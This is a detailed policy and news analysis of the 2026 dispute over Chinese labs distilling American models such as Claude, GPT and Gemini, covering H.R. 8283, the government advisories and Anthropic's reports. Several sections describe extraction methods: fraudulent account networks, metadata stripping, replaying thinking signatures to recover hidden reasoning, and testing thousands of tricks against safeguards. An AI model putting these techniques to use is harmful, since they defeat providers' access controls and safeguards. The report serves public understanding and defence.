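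A lab would have a stronger trade-secret claim over hidden reasoning traces, because it keeps them from customers. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that distillers had obtained them in full. Google said it had protected Gemini's, and Anthropic reported only that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's. Sokhansanj also mentioned a recent lawsuit that claimed jailbreaking was theft of trade secrets. Observers called the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court could rule on it.

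To sue for copyright infringement, a lab must own a protected work that the distiller copied. American law does not accept an AI system as an author, so text that a model wrote without enough human creativity has no copyright. The model's software may be protected, but the distiller never sees it. Even if the model's answers were protected, OpenAI and Anthropic assign their rights in them to the customer, here the distiller. A lab that sued would also have to argue that training on someone's text without permission is unlawful, while defending its own training as fair use. Patent law is no more help, according to Sokhansanj, and the leading labs have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

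A lab in this position would probably sue for both breach of contract and computer fraud. It might still decide not to sue, because the defendant could demand to see the lab's logs and detection methods, and publicity about the lab's own training data would be hard to avoid.

### What H.R. 8283 would do

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April, with Moolenaar as co-sponsor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) has a long official title, according to which the threat to national security comes from adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. That phrase suggests parameters or designs, which distillation does not ordinarily take. The bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" is closer to the conduct in dispute. It covers the unauthorised extraction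 of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model, if the querying does at least one of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions for such a purpose

The third condition is enough by itself, so a customer that gives its real name and pays its bills could still commit an "attack". The other AI model does not have to compete with the original.

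Only foreign persons and entities can be "entities of concern". The main targets are those based in China or Russia or controlled from there, but the definition also includes any foreign person who conducts a model extraction attack, wherever they are. It would therefore apply to a start-up in Toronto that conducted such an attack, but it would not apply to xAI, a US company, for distilling OpenAI's models.

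Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic had used all of these signs in February. Some would also fit a reseller serving many unrelated programmers, and the bill as introduced sets no standard of proof that would require officials to rule out that explanation.

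A separate provision covers resellers. It would define a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign business that knowingly supplies accounts to get entities of concern past a lab's location restrictions. The bill exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression.

Officials would have 180 days from enactment to identify attackers and account providers, and another 30 to report to Congress. They would then publish an AI Model Extraction Attackers List, naming those found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The list could stay online for up to five years. The bill as introduced gave much of this work to the State Department, but the committee moved it to the Commerce Department, according to IAPS.

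The bill would penalise companies by restricting exports to them, and it does not make distillation a crime. A panel of agencies would have to vote on whether to add offenders, and affiliates at least half-owned by them, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Read literally, the bill requires a vote only on attacks that happen after the first assessment. It would not require one on the campaigns Anthropic reported in February unless they continued, though the government could list the companies behind them under its existing powers.

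The President could also choose to freeze offenders' property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing with it. This power would cover attackers identified in the first assessment. Anyone who broke the sanctions would face the usual civil and criminal penalties. The bill exempts food, medicine, humanitarian aid, international obligations on admitting foreigners, and the government's own intelligence, law enforcement and security work. It does not count model training as an attack if the training complies with the provider's terms or has the provider's permission. It has no separate exemption for research.

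### How far the bill got

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to IAPS. CBO's cost estimate of 28 May, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), also describes the bill as ordered reported by the committee, the step before the full House can consider it. Just Security noted that the bill might be included in the annual defence bill, but would still need to pass both chambers and get the President's signature.

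Huxiu reported on 10 July that the House had already passed H.R. 8283, though its summary of the article gives no date or vote count. The article credits an image to the American think tank ITIF and makes much the same argument as ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, which wrote that the Foreign Affairs Committee had "unanimously passed" the bill. The committee vote was probably mistaken for a House vote in the retelling. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass the bill. The record suggests that at the start of December 2026 it had only committee approval and was not law.

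### The dispute over the bill

Supporters of the House bill see distillation as a way around American chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that China can distil closed American models "instead of training its own", and that the bill would close this loophole. The argument is overstated, because a distiller still has to train its own model. But if answers from Claude reduce the number of experiments a Chinese lab has to run, the lab can do more with the chips it has.

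Just Security argues more persuasively from incentives. A lab that harvests answers from a rival's model risks losing some accounts, which it can cheaply replace, and may gain months of work. Only a government can make the risk outweigh the gain. Because the sanctions are optional, the President could offer to withhold them from a company that stopped harvesting. The mandatory assessment would also have to examine the economic and security consequences of successful attacks. Just Security hopes it will show how much distillation contributed to each lab's models, which nobody outside the labs knows.

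The Center for Data Innovation doubts that penalties would deter state-backed companies, which might treat them as a cost of doing business. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, by one of the center's writers (Maldonado, 2026), still argues that Congress should pass the bill after fixing several faults in it.

Maldonado first objects to the role of private contracts. Providers write their own terms and change them often, and many of their prohibitions have little to do with security. For example, Google's general terms forbid using its AI-generated content to develop any kind of machine learning model. Under the bill, a provider that adopted such a term would expose more conduct to federal sanctions without a vote in Congress. She would instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities. The hypothetical cases below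 show the difference, assuming the provider's terms forbid training any other model on its answers.

| Case | Open to listing or sanctions under the bill as introduced? | Open to them under Maldonado's test? |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company uses 600 false names to collect two million answers for a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| A Toronto start-up uses its own name to collect two million answers for a chatbot | Yes | No |
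| A researcher in Lyon uses her own name to collect 5,000 answers for an academic paper on training small models | Yes | No |
| An Ohio start-up uses its own name to collect two million answers for a chatbot | No. Its conduct fits the definition of an attack, but the penalties apply only to foreign parties | No |

Under Maldonado's test, the Toronto start-up would escape sanctions even though it had taken as much as the Shenzhen company. The provider could still sue the start-up for breach of contract, which would be much easier because the start-up signed up under its own name in a friendly country.

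The second objection is about evidence. Maldonado expects officials to base public listings on what AI companies disclose, so an innocent organisation could be listed without being shown why. She wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing while keeping classified sources secret. The bill as introduced bars officials from publishing a provider's confidential information on the list without the provider's permission. Unless Congress changes that clause, an accuser could keep much of the evidence against a competitor out of the summary.

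CBO's estimate also suggests that the government would have little capacity to check the companies' claims. CBO expects the information-sharing platforms and reports to need the equivalent of five full-time employees, at a total cost of $35 million from 2026 to 2031. Intelligence agencies might do additional work, but five people could not closely audit logs like Anthropic's 16 million exchanges.

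Maldonado also wants explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development. CBO expects the bill to affect very few additional people or entities, so the researcher in Lyon would be an unlikely target, but she might still drop the project if her university's lawyers thought the definition could cover it. The bill protects only closed-source models from extraction, but sanctions could also affect Americans who build on open ones. If the President blocked dealings with Moonshot, for example, Anysphere would need to know whether it could keep using the Kimi model that Composer 2 is built on. According to Just Security, many American firms will probably face the same question. Cloud companies have also complained that they would have to screen customers for links to listed labs.

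Maldonado also asks the government to explain its own conduct. The Defense Department wants models free of usage policies that limit lawful military work, and she cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries. That could tempt the military to use training to get around the refusals. She accepts that distilling a model the government has lawfully bought or licensed differs from fraud, but wants Congress to write the distinction into the bill. She also recommends federal standards for detecting extraction. A bipartisan bill took up that idea in October, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

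IAPS wants a tougher bill. It wants to bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, with exemptions for security and research, and to continue the annual assessments for at least five years instead of three. It also wants Congress to treat anyone found to have conducted an extraction attack as having taken part in significant trade-secret theft. This would allow further sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 without proof that a secret was taken.

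Sokhansanj warns against this last step. If the law defines distillation as theft to sanction Chinese companies, he expects the definition to spread into private lawsuits, where large labs could use it against smaller American competitors and open-model developers. He wants the government to share information about fraudulent accounts, help labs bring computer-fraud cases, and give companies an antitrust safe harbour. Before the government goes further, he wants the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities or removes safeguards, and whether open-weight models that anyone can already download would provide the same help.

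## July to September 2026: the US government names Chinese companies

The White House memo of April 2026 blamed foreign entities based mainly in China. In July its author publicly accused one company, Moonshot AI, and in September three federal agencies accused six companies.

### Kimi K3 and the White House accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it is one of the largest open-weight models ever. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on a blind comparison by Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. For front-end coding, which produces the visible part of a website, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3 was also cheaper than Fable 5, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $50, though DeepSeek's V4 cost $0.87 (Fortune, 2026).

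On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI developers with sanctions, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, who had written the April memo, posted on X that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios also described a "sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, which switched between access methods to avoid detection. He alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

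Both allegations could be true, but if advanced chips explain much of K3's ability, distillation need not explain as much.

Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to develop K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, nevertheless called the alleged copying "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. The copyright point is a good objection to Helberg's description, but it doesn't help to establish what Moonshot did.

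Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration defended open-weight models in general that same week. It suggested that distinguishing between these models and Chinese companies could allow action against the companies without broad limits on models that American businesses use. Any sanctions on Moonshot would still affect some of those businesses. Fortune reported that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to an earlier Kimi model.

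### Whether Moonshot had time to copy Fable

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically to Kratsios that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". News reports put K3's launch a day later. Chow found that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used Fable in the time available.

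Xian's argument weakens the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. Training a base model of that size takes far longer than two weeks, so most of K3 must have existed before Fable's public release. But developers usually add a teacher model's answers during fine-tuning, near the end. DeepSeek reported that the main training that turned V3 into R1 took about 80 hours on 512 chips. A lab with a nearly finished model and a working system for collecting answers could plausibly add some of Fable's within two weeks, though it would have little time left for testing.

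The timing also doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from older Claude models, which had been on sale for months. Kratsios's claim about Fable is therefore harder to believe than the general claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, for which Anthropic had published some evidence from accounts in February.

### The replies from Beijing and from American companies

China's embassy had called the April memo "pure slander", according to Fox, writing for PC Gamer. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on 27 July, in the first direct response by the Chinese government to the accusation over K3. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, sets out the ministry's position:

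- The accusations lack factual and legal bases, and Washington is using them to "stigmatize and sanction" Chinese companies.
- Chinese models came out at around the same time as the leading American ones, and some lead the world in certain fields.
- Innovation is not any one party's exclusive privilege, and the American approach is "AI hegemony".
- China will take "all necessary measures" against actions that substantially undermine its interests.

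The last point is a threat of countermeasures, but the ministry did not name any. It also called for more dialogue on AI and urged Washington to listen to businesses in both countries. It noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The ministry's argument about release dates has the same limit as Xian's, because a model released at the same time as one American model could still have been distilled from another. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the statement, also noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. These claims are consistent only if Chinese companies limit their distillation to their own models, other Chinese models, or models whose owners permit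 it.

Fortune reported one example that supports the ministry's claim that American companies distil Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, released the day before K3. This was distillation in the ordinary sense, but unlike in the case Kratsios alleged, Thinking Machines did not need false accounts because Moonshot had published K2.5's parameters.

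Some of the largest American technology companies also opposed a broad response. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. According to Caixin Global (2026), the signatories called distillation an essential technique for evaluating and improving models, and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through targeted legal and commercial rules. The signatories have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta releases open-weight models and used distillation to make the one it published in August. Microsoft's signature is more surprising, because its security researchers had reported the suspicious traffic that started the case against DeepSeek.

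### The advisory of 8 September

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory alleged that since at least late 2024 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

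The agencies said the companies reached these models through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, services that combine many models behind one API, and proxy resellers known as "transfer stations". The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request. When a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another.

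SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also reports that, according to the advisory, StepFun divided requests among a pool of employees' accounts and some companies automatically stripped identifying metadata from their requests. Metadata was Anthropic's best published evidence for naming DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, so stripping it would make later attributions harder.

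The agencies recommended that American AI companies do three things:

- detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage
- subtly alter the replies they give to suspected distillers, so that the replies are worth less as training data
- share intelligence, so that model providers, cloud companies and API services can recognise a campaign spread across all of them

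The agencies' most ambitious claim is that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, which show how much effort went into collecting answers. But a lab could collect many answers that add little to its model. To establish their claim, the agencies would need to know how much of each model's ability came from distillation, which researchers have since tried to estimate.

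The phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" is a limited claim. Under American intelligence agencies' standard definitions, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. Knowing about the campaigns is also much weaker than directing them, and Chinese officials could have read about them in Anthropic's February post. SecureWorld observed that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns and offered the government's awareness as an inference.

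### The problem with the dates

The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. It later released updated versions under the same or similar names, and the agencies may have meant those. The table shows the earliest version that each listed model could have helped to train, judging only by release dates.

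| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3 and R1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
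| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, with about two weeks to spare |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | End of September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table omits "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the exact names of any OpenAI models. If the agencies meant GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, only GPT-4o mini came out in time for the original R1.

Later versions therefore explain much of the list but not the stated period. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, so DeepSeek could hardly have distilled it by the middle of that year. The agencies may have got the end date wrong. They may also have gathered records of every American model DeepSeek used and linked all of those records to its two best-known products. In that case, the list would be evidence that DeepSeek queried the models, but poor evidence of what it did with the answers.

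The agencies contradicted DeepSeek's denial that the original R1 had copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but they published no prompts, account records or test results. Based on the dates, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" could have contributed to R1, and none of them is a reasoning model like R1.

Moonshot's list has oddities too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Moonshot could have run GPT-oss-20b on its own computers without an OpenAI account, so its presence on the list does not show that Moonshot evaded any restriction. The list also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, more than a year before the agencies say Moonshot's campaign began. The agencies may have meant a later model with a similar name.

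Some of what they attributed to MiniMax isn't distillation. They wrote that it used Claude Code for its own software development, and used hidden instructions to try to make the tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. Using Claude Code from China breaks Anthropic's rules, but writing software with it doesn't necessarily train a rival model. Critics had offered this kind of heavy use in February as another explanation for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges.

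### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Stan (2026) wrote that the advisory's sharpest criticism was of DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies called the figure misleading because it left out the "true cost" of data acquired through distillation.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 stated that the figure covered only the final training of that model, at an assumed rental price for chips, and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure is easily mistaken for the full cost of building V3 or for the cost of R1.

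The price of the harvested answers would not change the figure much either. At Fable's $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $500,000, or about 9% of $5.6 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found resellers offering access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what American labs spent to create the models that wrote the answers. DeepSeek would have benefited from that spending without paying for it, but the size of the benefit would depend on how much the answers helped.

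### How much the agencies knew independently

The advisory would be much stronger evidence if the agencies had established its claims themselves. SecureWorld's account shows that some of it matches company disclosures. The agencies wrote that MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which Anthropic had reported in February. They also cited industry reports of proxy networks running tens of thousands of accounts. Caixin Global described OpenAI and Anthropic as heavily championing the investigation.

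Other details suggest that the agencies had additional sources. They listed Gemini and Grok models, accused StepFun, and described software that checked the quality of replies to detect a provider's countermeasures. That software would run on the Chinese companies' computers, so a provider's request logs would not directly record it. The NSA might have learned of it by collecting foreign communications, or an American company might have found it in code that a Chinese engineer pasted into a chatbot. The agencies did not identify their sources, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advisory confirms Anthropic's claims rather than repeating them.

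ChinaTalk also disputed the account of proxy resellers in earlier American accusations. It described a large grey market that operates openly on shopping and code-sharing sites and serves ordinary Chinese developers, with only a handful of labs among its users. If that is right, tracing requests to a reseller does little to identify who sent them.

### Anthropic's 190 million exchanges

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a long report on misuse of its models. In the last chapter, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of distillation. The government had already named five of them, but not Xiaomi or SenseTime. Anthropic did not accuse StepFun, the sixth company on the government's list.

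Its counts cover different periods, so the totals are hard to compare. The daily averages below divide each minimum by the number of days in its period, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days.

| Lab | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
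| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | No count | | |
| MiniMax | No count | | |

The counts add up to about 190 million, nearly 12 times the total Anthropic reported in February. DeepSeek's count rose about 80-fold, so Nathan Lambert's argument that its February count was negligible does not apply to the new one.

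Alibaba accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or about 860 a day per account. In February the average was about 690 per account over an entire campaign. Each request included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. A person using Claude to write software has little reason to attach that instruction to every request, so it is better evidence of distillation than the volume alone.

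Anthropic's September chapter does not reconcile its Alibaba figures with those the company gave senators in June. Anthropic told the senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September chapter describes much smaller pools of accounts but counts many more exchanges. Subtracting all 29 million from the September count leaves at least 122 million that the June letter did not include. Even if the June count stopped on June 1, Alibaba would have had to average 2 million exchanges a day until the end of July to reach that number. Alibaba may have sustained that rate, or Anthropic may have attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing to the senators.

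Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which complicated attribution. Counting all of a shared account's requests as one company's would inflate that company's total. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions but did not explain how it divided the requests from shared accounts.

### Hidden reasoning and redirected customers

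The September report also describes how labs obtained reasoning traces that Anthropic tries to hide. Claude's API returns a code called a thinking signature in place of the raw trace. When the customer continues the conversation, Anthropic's servers use the signature to look up the trace so Claude can build on its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved signatures, sent them back in new sessions and got Claude to write out the corresponding reasoning. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

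In February, Anthropic had reported only that Moonshot tried to do this. If the new claims are accurate, they would also strengthen a trade-secret lawsuit.

Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly used Claude to answer some of their own customers. It said that in one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, displayed Claude's replies as Kimi's and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers using coding tools such as Claude Code and passed their requests to Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

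The practice would give a lab realistic programming tasks, good answers and satisfied customers. The exchange counts therefore include some requests whose immediate purpose was to serve a customer, and Anthropic did not say what share of them the labs used for training.

According to Anthropic, the redirected requests included surveillance footage from Chengdu, which a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military thought they were giving to Kimi, and live credentials for a Russian government database, which were sent to DeepSeek. If the account is accurate, Chinese companies exposed their own country's security data to an American company. An outsider could test a claim of redirection more easily than a claim about training, by sending prompts to Kimi or DeepSeek from a coding tool and checking whether the replies came from Claude. The test would work only while the redirection continued.

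Anthropic may also have gained better evidence of training than it had in February. It wrote that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. People who ask Claude for help with a program normally send it some of the code, so Anthropic could have seen in its logs what a lab planned to do with the answers. Anthropic also wrote that Alibaba used harvested transcripts to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and used Claude for parts of its research. It could have based this on similar code, but it published none.

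The case against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic wrote that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company. It inferred that the purpose was to harvest conversations, because the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A reseller interested only in profit might offer the same models, since its customers can buy Chinese ones directly. Anthropic did not name the shell company, so nobody else could investigate its connection to MiniMax.

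### Anthropic's account and the charge over Fable

Anthropic's report gives little support to the accusation that began the summer's dispute, that Moonshot had used Fable 5 to train K3. Kratsios and the three agencies had both stated this. Anthropic operates Fable and would have the records, yet it described the campaigns as targeting its Opus models. In the ten days it examined, the "vast majority" of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus.

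Anthropic also wrote that only one distillation case in the report involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models. It did not identify the case there, but the only attempt to distill Fable that it describes is Zhipu's. Zhipu wanted Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found that the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

Moonshot could still have distilled Fable through traffic that Anthropic left out, or through a reseller whose requests Anthropic could not attribute. The government might also have evidence that Anthropic lacks. But the published record contains detailed allegations only about Moonshot and Opus, and the claim about Moonshot and Fable rests on the government's assertion alone.

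### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of using wide-scale distillation to improve its models, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. OpenAI's February memo to Congress had focused on DeepSeek. The agencies had already listed several OpenAI models among Moonshot's sources, including GPT-4o, which they said Moonshot had used to train Kimi K2.

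Two American companies, now including OpenAI, and the US government have accused Moonshot. How strongly OpenAI's accusation confirms the others depends on whether OpenAI identified Moonshot from its own records or started from someone else's list of suspects. Earlier that month, the agencies had advised companies to share that kind of information. The same uncertainty applied to Anthropic's unnamed partners in February.

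## Autumn 2026: how much rival models owe to copying

How many of a rival's answers a lab collected, how much they helped, and whether it could have managed without them are separate questions, but American officials have often treated them as one. The NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "core" of six Chinese companies' strategy and added that such companies "see significantly shorter AI development timelines". In November the chairmen of two House committees made a similarly strong claim in a joint report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

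Claims about copying, savings and dependence need different evidence. Account records can show that a lab copied. Showing that copying saved money or time requires estimating what the lab would have spent without it. Showing that Chinese labs could not have kept up otherwise would require knowing how good their models would be if they had never been trained on American models' answers.

### What SCSP and Reuters found

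The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published a report in October that compiled the accusers' disclosures, described how answers pass through proxy resellers, and compared American and Chinese models over time. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP's online companion to the report, gives a headline figure of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude by Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, though the minimum figures it lists for the four companies add up to 45.35 million. All of these figures come from Anthropic, and SCSP labels them allegations that nobody has independently verified, so the total adds no support to Anthropic's account. It also leaves out the roughly 190 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in September.

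SCSP compared Chinese and American models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate reading, the best Chinese models were 26 points behind the best American ones in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 points behind in November 2025. SCSP recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that they cannot be separated from the effects of distillation using benchmark scores.

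The three agencies say the campaigns began by late 2024, so the gap roughly tripled at the end of that series while the alleged copying was going on. This makes it harder to argue that copying decides the size of the gap. The gap might have grown even more without the copying, but the scores don't show whether it would have either.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published its findings in November in an article carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). The documents show distillation spreading from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies are writing software to automate it and hiring people to prepare the training material. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though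 its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A third team, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then trained a small model on the plans.

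This is better evidence of copying than a provider's summary of its logs, because the people who did the copying described it themselves. It is much weaker evidence about the products in dispute. Academics who name OpenAI's model in a published paper are disclosing their use of it, not concealing it with thousands of fake accounts, and a research model that learned to plan from GPT-4o is not Kimi K3. The collection also cannot show what share of Chinese AI development depends on distillation, because it includes only documents about distillation.

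Reuters reported only conflicting opinions on how much Chinese models owe to copying. A US official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of the three, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

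### The same exchanges as 0.2% and as 20 times

Suppose each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure yielded 2,000 tokens of text. That makes 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and used about 800,000 examples in the second round of fine-tuning that produced R1. So the exchanges come to

32 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion = 0.2% of V3's training text

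16 million ÷ 800,000 = 20 times R1's fine-tuning set

The estimated number of tokens copied depends heavily on the length of an exchange, which is a guess. In Interconnects in February, Nathan Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents, and got a total of 150 billion to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares Lambert's range with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that R1's fine-tuning set held 6.4 billion tokens.

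| Amount collected | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each | V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens | 0.2% |
| Lambert's 150 billion to 400 billion tokens | V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens | 1% to 2.7% |
| 190 million exchanges (September), at 2,000 tokens each | V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens | 2.6% |
| 16 million exchanges | R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples | 20 times |
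| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges (February) | R1's 800,000 fine-tuning examples | 19% |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at 2,000 tokens each | R1's 6.4 billion fine-tuning tokens | 5% |

CNAS wrote that even if the tokens were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". By CNAS's own figures, a third of Lambert's range is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the size of that set, or one order of magnitude at most.

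Comparing the exchanges with V3's training text understates their importance, because developers train a base model on trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages to teach it language and general knowledge. They mostly use a teacher's answers later, when much less text has a much larger effect on how the model behaves. The fine-tuning comparison overstates the exchanges' importance by setting three companies' exchanges against one company's training set and treating every exchange as a finished example. A coding agent might send 100 requests to complete one task. If MiniMax's did, its 13 million exchanges would come to 130,000 tasks, some of which the developer would throw away as failures or duplicates.

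The volume of output is also a poor measure of its value. When Claude grades an essay from 1 to 10, its useful output may be a single token. When it cleans a data set, it may read a hundred pages and keep two. By contrast, the ten-thousandth answer to an easy programming question adds almost nothing to a model trained on the first 9,999. Lambert also mentions many cases in which a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made the student model worse.

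### What a lab saves

Training on a stronger model's answers can save a lab work. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other models. He notes that American labs pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. A stronger model supplies much of the same quality at far lower cost. Lambert describes distillation as also a way to get more computing power. His own team used millions of hours of chip time to generate synthetic data for its open model, Olmo 3, and a lab short of chips can have that work done on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers.

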